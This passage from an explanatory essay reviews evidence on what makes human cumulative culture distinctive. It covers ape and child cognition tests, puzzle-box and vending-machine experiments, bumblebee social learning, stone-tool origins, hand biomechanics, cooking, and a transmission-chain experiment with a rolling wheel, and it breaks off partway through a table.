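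Herrmann and colleagues offer another reading of the causality results. Humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Pinker's view better than Boyd's. They add that the ability may have evolved first for understanding people and spread to objects later, but they cannot tell from their data which came first.

The tasks may also be too coarse to measure physical reasoning well. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, so either the apes' larger brains add little to the abilities tested, or the tasks don't detect what they add. If the tasks miss a difference between baboons and chimpanzees, they could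 also miss one between chimpanzees and children.

### Whether the test was fair to the apes

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) object that such experiments compare groups that differ in much more than species. They draw on Stephen Jay Gould's argument that intelligence testers had mistaken differences in upbringing and preparation for differences in inborn ability. The children come from Western European homes, while the captive apes have grown up cut off from European ways of interacting and are then tested by a human who expects them to understand those ways.

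Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their apes had grown up in close contact with the people who fed and cared for them. In earlier studies with the same social tasks, the researchers found no evidence that apes did much better with another ape than with a human. The children were also shyer than the apes about new people and objects, and an ape's boldness was unrelated to its social score. This evidence makes it unlikely that the apes did badly because the tester frightened or bored them. It does not answer the objection about upbringing, because keepers who feed apes every day do not raise them as parents raise toddlers.

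Early trauma may also have affected the scores, since many sanctuary apes are orphans. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* reports that 14 orphans did as well on social tasks as 14 young apes raised by their mothers, but that orphans did worse on physical tasks, with 12 apes in each group. If the same holds for Herrmann's apes, losing their mothers does not explain their low social scores, and apes raised by their mothers might have beaten the children on the physical tasks. However, the groups were small, and none of these apes had a childhood like a German toddler's.

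The argument continued in 2026, when *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* warned against dismissing a whole type of research setting without looking at the details. It recommends measuring how particular conditions affect apes as they grow up, and says that nobody should treat results from traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. Herrmann's experiment shows how the apes it tested performed, but it may well underestimate what chimpanzees could learn with a different upbringing.

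The children's upbringing raises a similar problem. Herrmann and colleagues tested them at two and a half because that is before reading, arithmetic and school, but by then a child has spent thousands of hours with adults who point at things, name them and show how they work. The children may have learnt some of their social skill from other people, and the experiment cannot separate that part from what they were born ready to do. The cultural intelligence hypothesis allows for some of the skill to be learnt, but it requires children to start with an advantage that an ape with the same upbringing would lack.

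According to Herrmann and colleagues, dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred them to live in human company. Part of the social score measures how well a subject responds to people's signals. Dogs have developed no technology, so this skill is evidently not enough to start one.

Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and much further through their development than the toddlers. Human brains mature slowly, so a defender of general intelligence could say that a child who ties with a ten-year-old chimpanzee at two and a half is already ahead for its age. Herrmann and colleagues also expect the gap in physical reasoning to widen, but they attribute this to children learning numbers, words for space and so on from other people. They cite a study in which young children and great apes preferred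 similar ways of orienting themselves in space, while older children preferred their own culture's way. This shows that culture can change a habit of thought, but not that it accounts for most of what an adult can work out and an ape cannot.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Herrmann's tasks test whether a subject can learn one thing from one person. Cumulative culture also requires people to build on what they have learnt. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues therefore made a box whose later solutions depended on the earlier ones. Sliding a door aside released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still to release the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children got bigger and more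 attractive stickers at each stage. Two individuals could work at the box at once while the rest of the group watched.

The children were three and four years old, and 15 of the 35 reached the third stage within two and a half hours. Of 33 chimpanzees who had the box for 30 hours, one reached the third stage and four more reached the second. Two capuchin monkeys reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. The experimenters then trained a chimpanzee in each of four more groups to work the whole box, but this did not greatly help the other chimpanzees in those groups.

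The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 times when one child taught another, always in words ("push that button there"), and 215 times when a child gave away a sticker it had won. Children also tended to repeat the action they had just seen. The monkeys and chimpanzees never taught each other or voluntarily gave food away. Every child who reached the third stage had at least one of instruction, gifts or a habit of copying. Of the eight children who never got past the start, seven had none of these.

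Dean and colleagues also tested several other reasons why animals might fail to build on one another's discoveries. They found, for example, that dominant chimpanzees did not keep the box to themselves, and that low-ranking chimpanzees drew as much attention as high-ranking ones when they worked at it. They concluded that cumulative culture requires teaching, imitation and generosity together.

They dismissed the possibility that some other factor made children both successful and well supported. But a keen child who stays at the box will probably get further and will also be there when others offer advice and stickers. Another result from the same experiment shows how easily this can happen. The stage a child reached had a correlation of 0.60 with the amount of instruction it received and 0.80 with the amount that others stole from it. The second correlation doesn't mean that theft helped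 children solve the box, because those who opened more doors had more to steal.

The rewards differed too. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy.

Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) raised a more serious difficulty in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, where they ran a control that the original experiment had lacked. They gave the same box to 35 children of the same age, one at a time, for at most twenty minutes each. Nine reached the third stage with nobody to copy and nobody to teach them or give them stickers. Dean and Kendal were also on this team.

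Working in a group still helped, but mostly by getting children started. In the groups, 27 of the 35 children solved at least the first stage, against 16 of the 35 who worked alone. Of the children who solved it, 56 per cent went on to the third stage in both conditions (15 of 27 in the groups and 9 of 16 alone). Reindl and colleagues suggest that being with others may have made children more willing to try the box, which may account for much of the difference.

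In the control, a quarter of the lone children solved the box within twenty minutes, while almost no chimpanzee solved it in thirty hours, so poor social learning cannot be the whole reason the chimpanzees failed. The children were better at solving the box by themselves, perhaps because they were more used to buttons and dials or keener on the rewards. Or they may have been better at physical reasoning than the two-year-olds who had tied with chimpanzees in Herrmann's tests, which would fit a gap that widens well before school.

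### Learning what one could not invent

Reindl and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two definitions of cumulative culture. Some researchers focus on the process and call a tradition cumulative if it improves as individuals learn and modify it. Others focus on the product and require a result that nobody could have reached alone. Dean's box meets only the first definition, because some children can solve it unaided.

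On the first definition, several animals have cumulative culture. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Within a decade macaques were washing them in the sea and dipping them again between bites, and by the 1980s some were digging their own pools where others could not steal from them. When experimenters kept replacing one bird in a pair of homing pigeons with a newcomer, the routes home became more efficient over successive pairings. But one macaque might have thought of digging a pool on its own, and one pigeon could have found the shorter route.

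Wild chimpanzees crack nuts with hammers and dig for honey and termites with techniques that vary from place to place. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes Christophe Boesch's case that these techniques developed through additions to simpler ones. It also notes the main weakness in his case, that researchers infer this history from present differences and have not watched it happen.

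In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) defend Tennie's earlier view that apes could invent all or most of their traditions for themselves. In their view, seeing others at a termite mound may draw a young chimpanzee to the place and the materials, but the chimpanzee then works out the technique on its own. If so, chimpanzees should be unable to learn a technique that they cannot invent.

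van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia with a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer go back, and the machine then released peanuts. Two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, had the machine in their enclosures for three months with about 75 balls lying around it. They tried hard, and each group once broke the lid off and ate the stored nuts, but nobody worked the drawer. The machines stayed for another eight months, less closely monitored, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

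The experimenters then trained one female in each group for about twenty minutes a day over eight days. Over the next two months 14 other chimpanzees learnt the trick. Each had been close by for at least nine successful demonstrations, and those who had seen more tended to learn sooner. By the most cautious estimate, an average chimpanzee that had seen ten solutions would learn more than five times as fast as one that had seen none. But one chimpanzee, Renate, saw 406 solutions and never learnt the trick, while another, Rachel, succeeded after seeing nine.

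This counts against the strict claim that apes cannot learn beyond what they can invent. But van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the actions or only learnt which objects mattered and where. The trained female was also not the only change in the second phase, because the machine now stood at the mesh of the chimpanzees' building, where a person delivered the nuts. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, van Leeuwen cautions that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to learn from others. Chimpanzees have failed some tasks even after demonstrations, including making sharp stone flakes.

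Bumblebees can do something similar. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box that held sugar solution under a lid. A bee had to first push a blue tab out of the way, without a reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. Even the bees chosen as demonstrators learnt the first step only when the experimenters put a temporary reward under the blue tab.

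Fifteen untrained bees then foraged alongside a demonstrator, and five learnt to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step. All five had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed. A bee that walked close behind a squeezing demonstrator would also squeeze through and find sugar at the end. Bridges and colleagues think it may have learnt by associating the movement with the reward, without imitation.

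If a bee can learn from another what it cannot discover alone, this ability does not set humans apart. It is also not enough to produce cumulative culture. Bumblebee colonies in temperate climates die out each year, and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers. In both experiments, humans designed the technique and taught it to the first animal. The animals kept it going among themselves, at least for a while, but none had to invent or improve it.

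Chimpanzees can build on earlier techniques, but they are often slow to adopt improvements they see. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees first practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a few switched. When the experimenters made the old method much less efficient, most of those that had watched her switched, and the majority could later combine parts of what they had learnt.

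### Culture without a ceiling

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think human culture is unique because it has no evident limit on what it can come to include. They compare it with animal cultures and with other things parents pass to offspring besides genes, such as chemical changes that affect how genes work. They find cumulative change and faithful transmission outside humans too, and conclude that neither is likely to explain why human culture has been so successful.

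The pigeons' routes improve until they are close to the best one, whereas computers can keep improving, and people can use them to design other new things. As Reindl and colleagues point out, other researchers had already suggested that open-endedness might distinguish human culture, and Dean's box could not have tested this because it has only three stages.

The proposal fits the animal evidence, but so far it describes the difference between humans and other animals more than it explains it. Something must allow humans to keep going where macaques and pigeons stop. Pinker could attribute this to causal reasoning, and Boyd and colleagues to social learning. The puzzle-box experiments do not favour either explanation, because the children did better than the chimpanzees both at solving the box alone and at learning from others.

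It is also hard to show that a tradition has reached its limit. Scientists have watched Imo's troop for decades, but someone who watched a group of early humans for that long might have seen no improvement. But ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) says there is evidence that chimpanzees have learnt to use tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years, so a shortage of time is probably not what has kept their tools simple.

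## Stone tools, hands and fire

Like chimpanzees today, our ancestors used simple tools, and enough of their stone tools survive to show how the tools changed. The makers were hominins, the group that includes humans and all our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Researchers can't run experiments on extinct hominins, so they study the tools, measure fossil hands, and watch living people and apes attempt the same work.

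The oldest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old and come from Lomekwi 3, a site west of Lake Turkana in Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues note in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (2015) that researchers had long supposed that the first toolmakers belonged to our own genus, *Homo*. But according to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*, *Homo* appeared only about 2.8 million years ago. The magazine Archaeology reported that the excavators found nearly 20 anvils, flakes and cores (the stones from which a maker strikes flakes), and that one flake fitted back onto its core. They found no hominin fossils there, so nobody knows who made the tools. Some archaeologists doubt that the stones belong to the layer that Harmand's team dated.

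The next tools, plain flakes of a type called Oldowan, appear from about 2.9 million years ago, the date *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* gives for a site at Nyayanga in Kenya. From about 1.8 million years ago, some hominins also made Acheulean handaxes, large tools flaked on both faces. By about 300,000 years ago, many toolmakers in Africa relied on prepared cores. They shaped the core with many small blows so that one more blow would detach a flake of roughly the form they wanted.

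### How to strike a flake

A right-handed toolmaker usually holds the core in the left hand and a hammerstone in the right. The blow has to land just inside the rim of the core, where the top surface and the side meet at an acute angle. A blow too close to the rim only crushes the edge, and one too far in will not split the stone unless the toolmaker strikes much harder. A good blow sends a crack down just under the surface of the core's side and detaches a flake with thin, sharp edges. A bulge near the point of impact and ripples spreading from it help archaeologists tell the flake from stone that broke in some other way.

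The left hand has to hold the core at the right angle and absorb the shock, while the right has to swing fast, hit a small target and keep hold of the hammer. *Teaching to make stone tools* describes an experiment with 30 beginners. Those who only watched and imitated struggled to land good blows. Those whose instructors used speech or gestures did better, because they learnt to attend to the angle and force of the blow.

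Removing a flake changes the core, so a careless maker soon runs out of usable edges. Making a handaxe takes more forethought, because the maker has to thin both faces without spoiling the outline. With a prepared core, most of the work is shaping the core so that it will yield the flake the maker has planned.

Easier ways to break a stone include swinging the core against a fixed rock, resting it on an anvil and hitting it from above, and throwing it. Archaeologists have identified the first two methods at Lomekwi.

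### Reinventing the flake

Many archaeologists took Oldowan flakes as the earliest evidence that hominins passed on techniques, partly because people in experiments make flakes better when someone shows them how. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) objected that such experiments show only that teaching helps. To find out whether it is necessary, they tested people who had nobody to learn from.

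Researchers put 28 people from a town in south-western Germany, one at a time, in a room for up to four hours. Each could see a reward inside a box whose door was held shut by a rope. The researchers provided a painted glass hemisphere, a river cobble and a granite block, and told participants only to get the reward using what was there. The researchers called every item an "object" and never mentioned cutting. A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 participants had known nothing about how to make stone tools, and two of those had never heard of them.

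All 25 participants tried at least one of the known flaking methods, and 22 made a cutting tool and used it without any hint. The two who had never heard of stone tools made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes. The solution was not obvious, since participants made an average of 18 other attempts on the box, such as pounding the rope or picking its fibres apart, before they produced a sharp edge. Together, the participants invented all four methods of striking a flake, including throwing, although only 5 of their 37 throws broke anything.

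It helped that these people were adults who had used knives and probably seen broken glass, and that the hemispheres were easy to flake. They also had modern brains and hands, so the experiment cannot show what a hominin could have invented. Their flakes differed slightly from Oldowan ones, and Snyder and colleagues do not claim that the participants reached the skill visible at some Oldowan sites. But the experiment does show that simple flakes alone do not prove that their makers had inherited a technique. Snyder and colleagues suggest that young hominins learnt from others where to find good stone and carcasses, and worked out the flaking for themselves.

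Experiments on whether apes can make stone tools have had mixed results. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of eleven chimpanzees, none of which made or used flakes. In another experiment, untrained orangutans struck stone against a fixed surface. The most famous ape toolmaker was Kanzi, a bonobo who had learnt to communicate with people using symbols. In the early 1990s the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick showed him how to strike a flake and use it to cut a cord that held a food box shut. Kanzi learnt to do this, then discovered that he could also make flakes by throwing a stone at the hard floor. When the researchers laid carpet, he pulled it back to expose the floor.

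After years of practice, the bonobo Kanzi still made smaller flakes than the Oldowan toolmakers at Gona in Ethiopia, and battered his cores more. His hands may have limited him, since bonobos have short thumbs and long, curved fingers, or he may not have understood which angles to look for. His success shows that an ape can learn to make flakes, but because he had grown up among people and seen the technique demonstrated, it doesn't show that apes would have started making them in the wild.

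Flakes can even appear by accident. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil break sharp flakes off stones by pounding them together, but take no interest in the flakes. The monkeys don't butcher animals, so they have little use for a blade. Early hominins may have differed from them partly in having something to cut.

If flaking is easy to reinvent, it should also be hard to lose for long. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. This fits either an unbroken chain of learners or many short losses, each ended by someone reinventing flaking.

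### Counting the steps

More complicated tools may be better evidence of inherited technique. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) therefore counted the steps toolmakers used. They compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*.

Paige (2022) explains the method in his doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*. He drew on earlier work by Perreault and others for a list of 33 possible steps, such as heating the stone, turning the core, grinding an edge and switching to a soft hammer. He wrote rules for deciding when a step counted as present, and recorded which steps the published reports on each site described. Each step counts once, however often the maker repeated it.

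To estimate what is possible without cumulative culture, Paige scored simpler technologies in the same way. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil use two steps. Those that fish for termites with brush-tipped probes use six, including stripping the leaves off a stem, splitting it and fraying the end with their teeth. Another baseline came from an experiment in which a skilled person struck flakes from random places on a core, with no plan for the finished shape. In at most five steps, this produced objects that looked like handaxes and even simple prepared cores.

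The ranges below come from Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and, for the oldest tools, Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

| Technology | Number of steps |
|---|---|
| Baselines: apes, beginners and random flaking | 1–6 |
| Tools from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
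| Tools from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Tools from the last 600,000 years | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins probably depended on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps to make, much like those of early modern humans, so the two species may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

The date depends heavily on how complex tools must be to count as evidence of cumulative culture. In his dissertation, Paige used 56 sequences and similar baselines to argue that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. One of his reasons was a site at Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, where he counted seven steps, one more than for the termite probe. In 2024 he and Perreault asked instead when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines, which made the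 date more than a million years later.

The counts may also overstate how much any one toolmaker had to know. Paige included every step reported at a site, even when the steps belonged to different ways of making tools. His longest sequence, 19 steps, came from a site in Finland about 10,000 years old, where people made blades using hard and soft hammers, punches and pressure. A single blade may not have gone through all 19. He counted the chimpanzees' steps in the same way, but a site with many kinds of tool has more steps to count.

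The sample also included only 12 sequences older than about 770,000 years, compared with 44 younger ones. A larger group is more likely to include an extreme case, so the highest counts should rise somewhat even if nothing else changes. But the median also rose, from 5 steps to 10, which sampling alone does not easily explain.

More fundamentally, the baselines do not measure what an intelligent adult could invent in a lifetime of making tools. The beginners in these experiments had only hours, and the random flaking deliberately left out planning. Nobody in Snyder's experiment was trying to make a prepared core. A gifted hominin who worked on the problem for years might therefore have managed ten steps, even if a chimpanzee could not. Chimpanzees also do more than their low counts suggest, since the University of Oxford's *Study shows that chimpanzees perform the same complex behaviours*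 (2024) reports that the sequences of actions they use with tools share many properties with human ones.

Other evidence points to the same broad period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because people then began to fix stone points and blades to wooden handles. Watching someone do this may not be enough to learn how to prepare the adhesive. Colagè and d’Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how much guidance learning each of 103 Stone Age practices would require. They concluded that hominins were openly explaining things to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both gestures and words. But they acknowledged that archaeologists who did not grow up with these techniques may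 misjudge how hard the techniques were to learn.

All of these dates could be too late. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that hominins may have accumulated improvements earlier in ropes, nets or wooden structures, which would have rotted away. Stone tools can show that a tradition had become complicated by a certain date, but hominins with simple stone tools may have made more complicated things from other materials.

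We also can't use step counts to decide between Pinker and Boyd. A long recipe might have grown through copying and lucky accidents, or because each maker understood the stone well enough to improve on the last maker's recipe. Paige and Perreault mention both improvements and "lucky errors".

### Thumbs and brains

Toolmaking requires a strong thumb to brace a stone against the fingers. In *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021) modelled a muscle that pulls the thumb across the palm. They calculated its torque, or turning effect, which is the muscle's force multiplied by the distance from the joint at which it acts. Torque is therefore greater if the muscle is stronger or if the shape of the bone gives it more leverage.

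Fossils don't preserve muscle, so the researchers ran the model twice for the older species, first with human muscle strength and then with chimpanzee muscle strength. With human muscles, the thumbs of *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a small brain, ranked between those of chimpanzees and humans. With chimpanzee muscles, they were close to a chimpanzee's. But two thumb bones from Swartkrans in South Africa, about two million years old, did clearly better than a chimpanzee's under either assumption.

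If the Lomekwi tools are as old as they seem, hominins were making tools more than a million years before the first thumb known to work this well. Resting a core on an anvil, or swinging it with both hands against a rock, requires less of the thumb than striking it freehand. This supports Henrich's view that toolmaking helped to shape the hand. The capuchins that crack nuts with stones have even less suitable thumbs. According to *Comparative anatomy of the Sapajus sp. (bearded capuchin) hand*, their thumb muscle bends the thumb but does not turn its pad to face the fingers.

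Karakostis and colleagues do not rule out toolmaking by *Australopithecus*, and their model covers only one muscle and one joint. They had only one specimen from each *Australopithecus* species, and the Swartkrans bones may belong to *Paranthropus*, a side branch of the hominins. Their sample also included *Homo naledi*, which lived about 300,000 years ago and had an efficient thumb but a small brain, so efficient thumbs and large brains evidently did not always go together.

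Researchers have also used brain scans to study the mental demands of toolmaking. In *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking* (2015), Stout, Hecht and colleagues trained people to make Oldowan and Acheulean tools, then scanned them while they judged what a planned blow would do to a half-finished tool and whether the blow was a good idea. People who made better judgements about strategy were more successful at making Acheulean tools, but not Oldowan ones. This supports the view that making an Acheulean handaxe requires more planning than making an Oldowan flake.

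In a related study the same year, Erin Hecht, Dietrich Stout and others scanned people before, during and after a two-year toolmaking course. During intense training, the wiring between regions at the front and side of the brain changed, more so in people who practised more. Much of the change reversed when participants practised less. *Exploring the cognitive underpinnings of early hominin stone tool use* notes that the same regions support tool use.

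The changes show how a brain adjusts to a skill within a lifetime, and children do not inherit them. Hecht and her colleagues suggest that natural selection could have favoured people whose brains adjusted more easily, but their experiment did not test this. Other physical skills have similar effects. In 2009, Jan Scholz and colleagues found changes in the brain's wiring after six weeks of juggling practice. As *From fossils to mind* points out, all such studies scan present-day brains, and nobody knows what happened in the brain of a *Homo erectus* making a handaxe.

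### Cooking and the date of fire

The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that fire changed the human body even more than stone tools did. In *Catching Fire* (2009), he concludes that *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago, cooked its food. Cooking softens food and makes more of its energy available, and *Homo erectus* had smaller teeth, a larger brain and probably a smaller gut than earlier hominins. It was also poorly built for climbing, so it presumably slept on the ground, where a fire would have kept predators away.

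People today depend on cooking. In 1999 Corinna Koebnick and colleagues reported on more than 500 Germans who ate mostly raw food, and about 30 per cent of the women under 45 had irregular periods or none. These people could buy food from all over the world, so foragers who ate everything raw would probably fare worse. But humans have now used fire for a long time, so this evidence cannot show when the dependence began.

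Archaeologists have found little sign of fire as early as Wrangham's argument requires. The best evidence from before the Middle Pleistocene (which began about 770,000 years ago) comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Francesco Berna and colleagues found burnt bone and plant ash there about a million years old, so far inside the cave that a natural fire is unlikely to have reached them. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, clusters of burnt flint suggest hearths about 780,000 years ago. Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa reviewed the European sites in 2011 and found no sign of regular fire use until 300,000 to 400,000 years ago, although hominins had lived through European winters long before that.

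Part of the disagreement is about what counts as controlling fire. A group can take a burning branch from a wildfire and keep it alight without knowing how to start a new one. The earliest good evidence of people making fire comes from Barnham in England and is about 400,000 years old. Archaeologists reported in 2025 that they had found heated soil there, along with fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives sparks when struck with flint. Wrangham's supporters can reply that wind and rain remove the traces of small open fires, so the lack of older evidence is a weaker objection than it seems.

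But stone tools and meat could account for at least part of the shrinking of teeth that Wrangham attributes to cooking. In 2016 Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman measured how hard people had to chew raw meat and root vegetables. They estimated that hominins who got a third of their food from meat, sliced it with stone tools and pounded their vegetables would have chewed about a sixth less often and a quarter less forcefully than on a diet of unprocessed plants. On present evidence, fire looks more like an addition to an existing way of life than the cause of *Homo erectus*.

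### Animals and people without hands

Hands made flaking and fire-making possible, but an animal can make tools without them. New Caledonian crows use their bills. A crow breaks off a forked twig, trims it and shapes the end into a hook, which it uses to pull grubs out of holes. Its bill is unusually straight for a crow's, which helps it hold the tool in line with its eyes. Toolmaking still requires some body part that can do the work, and a crow's bill can't deliver the blow needed to split a stone.

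A good grip is evidently not enough to produce civilisation. Octopuses have eight strong, flexible arms and solve problems well, but the most they are known to do with objects is carry coconut shells for shelter and pile up stones. Most species live only a year or two, and mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so they don't teach their young. Elephants live for decades in close families and can pick up a coin or uproot a tree with their trunks, but their technology goes little further than stripping branches to swat flies.

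Dolphins are the best case for the importance of hands, but we cannot tell whether they lack technology because they lack hands or because they live in the sea. They are intelligent, live long and learn from one another. In Shark Bay, Australia, some wear sponges on their snouts to protect themselves while they search the seabed for fish, and calves learn this from their mothers. They can grip only with their mouths. They also live in water, where nobody can light a fire and a swung stone loses much of its force.

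Only one lineage has developed complex technology, and it had hands, large brains and long childhoods, and lived on land. Comparing species therefore cannot show which of these traits were necessary. The physical work involved is a better reason to think that something like a hand was necessary, because people had to strike stone, tie cord and tend fires before anyone could build machines to do these jobs.

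Once other people have done this work, an individual can contribute a great deal without using their hands. By the early 1970s, motor neurone disease had left the physicist Stephen Hawking unable to write out equations. He learnt to work with geometrical pictures in his head, and in 1974 he published his argument that black holes emit radiation. Later he lost his voice too, and wrote and lectured through a computer that he eventually controlled with a cheek muscle.

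Hawking had used his hands normally until his early twenties, so he might have needed them to learn the concepts he later used. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, provide a better test. Many of them never walk and have weak arms from early childhood. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues gave intelligence tests to 96 children and teenagers with the disease, who scored at least as well as their siblings and other healthy children. Most could still use their hands to some extent, so the study does not show that a child could learn to reason without being able to handle objects. But it makes it unlikely that learning to reason requires normal strength and movement.

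These children could learn from people who talked to them and put things in front of them. Hawking had colleagues to write down his calculations, engineers to build his computer and astronomers to operate telescopes. If nobody in his society had been able to use their hands, there would have been no telescopes, and no written mathematics for him to learn.

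## Experiments on whether people must understand a tool to improve it

In laboratory experiments, psychologists can ask people who improve something why their changes helped. Archaeologists can count the steps that went into a stone tool, but they can't ask its maker why any of them helped. To imitate generations, psychologists often use a transmission chain, in which each participant receives the results of the one before. For each participant, they can measure how good the tool has become and how well the participant understands it. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, the tool can improve while understanding stays the same.

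Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people must understand a tool to improve it in an experiment in Lille, and published the results in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight of about 100 grams on each. The wheel rolled one metre down sloping rails, and participants had to place the weights to make it roll down as fast as possible. Each weight could go in 12 positions, which made 20,736 possible wheels. Participants chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter then set up the real wheel and released it.

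The 140 participants were mostly students, and the researchers divided them between two conditions, each with 14 chains of five people. Everyone had five attempts. All but the first person in each chain could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Participants earned more if their own wheels were fast and if the next person's were too. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs shown on a screen would be faster.

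### What makes the wheel fast

One of the two properties that determine the wheel's speed is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin. Each weight adds to this its mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the axle. The outermost position was nearly six times as far from the axle as the innermost, so a weight there added about 33 times as much. A wheel with its weights close to the axle therefore picks up speed more easily.

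The centre of mass is the point at which an object balances. If all four weights are equally far out, the wheel's centre of mass lies on the axle. If the top weight is further out than the others, the centre of mass lies above the axle, and as the wheel starts to turn, the heavy part falls and helps it turn. The heavy part also helps if it starts at the upper right, on the downhill side, but if it starts at the upper left, the wheel tends to roll back up the rails.

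Moving a weight outwards to get this push also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheels were a compromise. One good design kept three weights close to the axle and moved only the top one out. Another moved the top and right-hand weights out.

On their last attempt, the first people in the chains made wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, a descent of about 29 seconds. By the fifth person, the average was 145.7 metres an hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel went at about 154 metres an hour, or about 23 seconds. The average score on the test of understanding hardly changed. It was 4.6 out of 10 for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth.

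In the second condition, participants could also write the next person a short theory of what made the wheel fast. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 15 got one about the moment of inertia, 17 about the centre of mass, and 6 about both, while 18 got an irrelevant one. The wheels improved about as quickly as they did without theories.

Participants who had read a theory that the weights should be close to the axle mostly made compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to see what an unbalanced wheel could do. In the test, they did better than people without a theory on questions about inertia but worse on questions about balance. People who inherited a theory about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. Some participants without a theory happened to try only balanced or only unbalanced wheels, and their understanding was uneven in the same way. This suggests that a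 theory misled people mainly by narrowing what they tried.

Participants' understanding did not rise in this experiment, but they had some from the start. Guessing evenly among the three possible answers would have given a score of about 3.3. In both conditions, participants also tended to put the centre of mass on the axle or to the upper right of it, where it helps. They may have known to do this from an intuitive sense of how heavy things fall, from similar objects or from school. Each person could have applied the same modest understanding to a better wheel than the previous person had started with. The experiment therefore shows that a tool can improve without growing understanding, but it leaves open whether some understanding is needed.

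The task was also simple enough for luck to help a lot. Someone who tried 25 of the possible wheels at random would, on average, find one better than about 96 per cent of them. A bowmaker could not rely on luck, because most random arrangements of wood, sinew and string would not shoot at all. He would need some idea of which designs to try. Derex and his co-authors argued instead that if students can't work out a device that depends on two variables, they are unlikely to work out a bow, which depends on many. The Hadza bowmakers' partial understanding of their own bows fits this argument.

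### What the test could miss

The psychologist François Osiurak, in Lyon, saw the Lille result while he and Emanuelle Reynaud were writing an article that argued nearly the opposite. He recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that a few weeks later they noticed the test offered three answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference"), and "no difference" was always wrong. Participants who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might have chosen "no difference" for about a third of the pairs.

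The format also penalises people who understand only part of the problem. Suppose someone knows that the weights should be close to the axle but thinks that balance is irrelevant. In the Lille test, five pairs of wheels differed in their moment of inertia and five in their centre of mass. She would get the first five right and might answer "no difference" to the others. If she had to pick a wheel, she would guess and get about half of them right. The table gives the expected scores out of 10:

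| What the person knows | With "no difference" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
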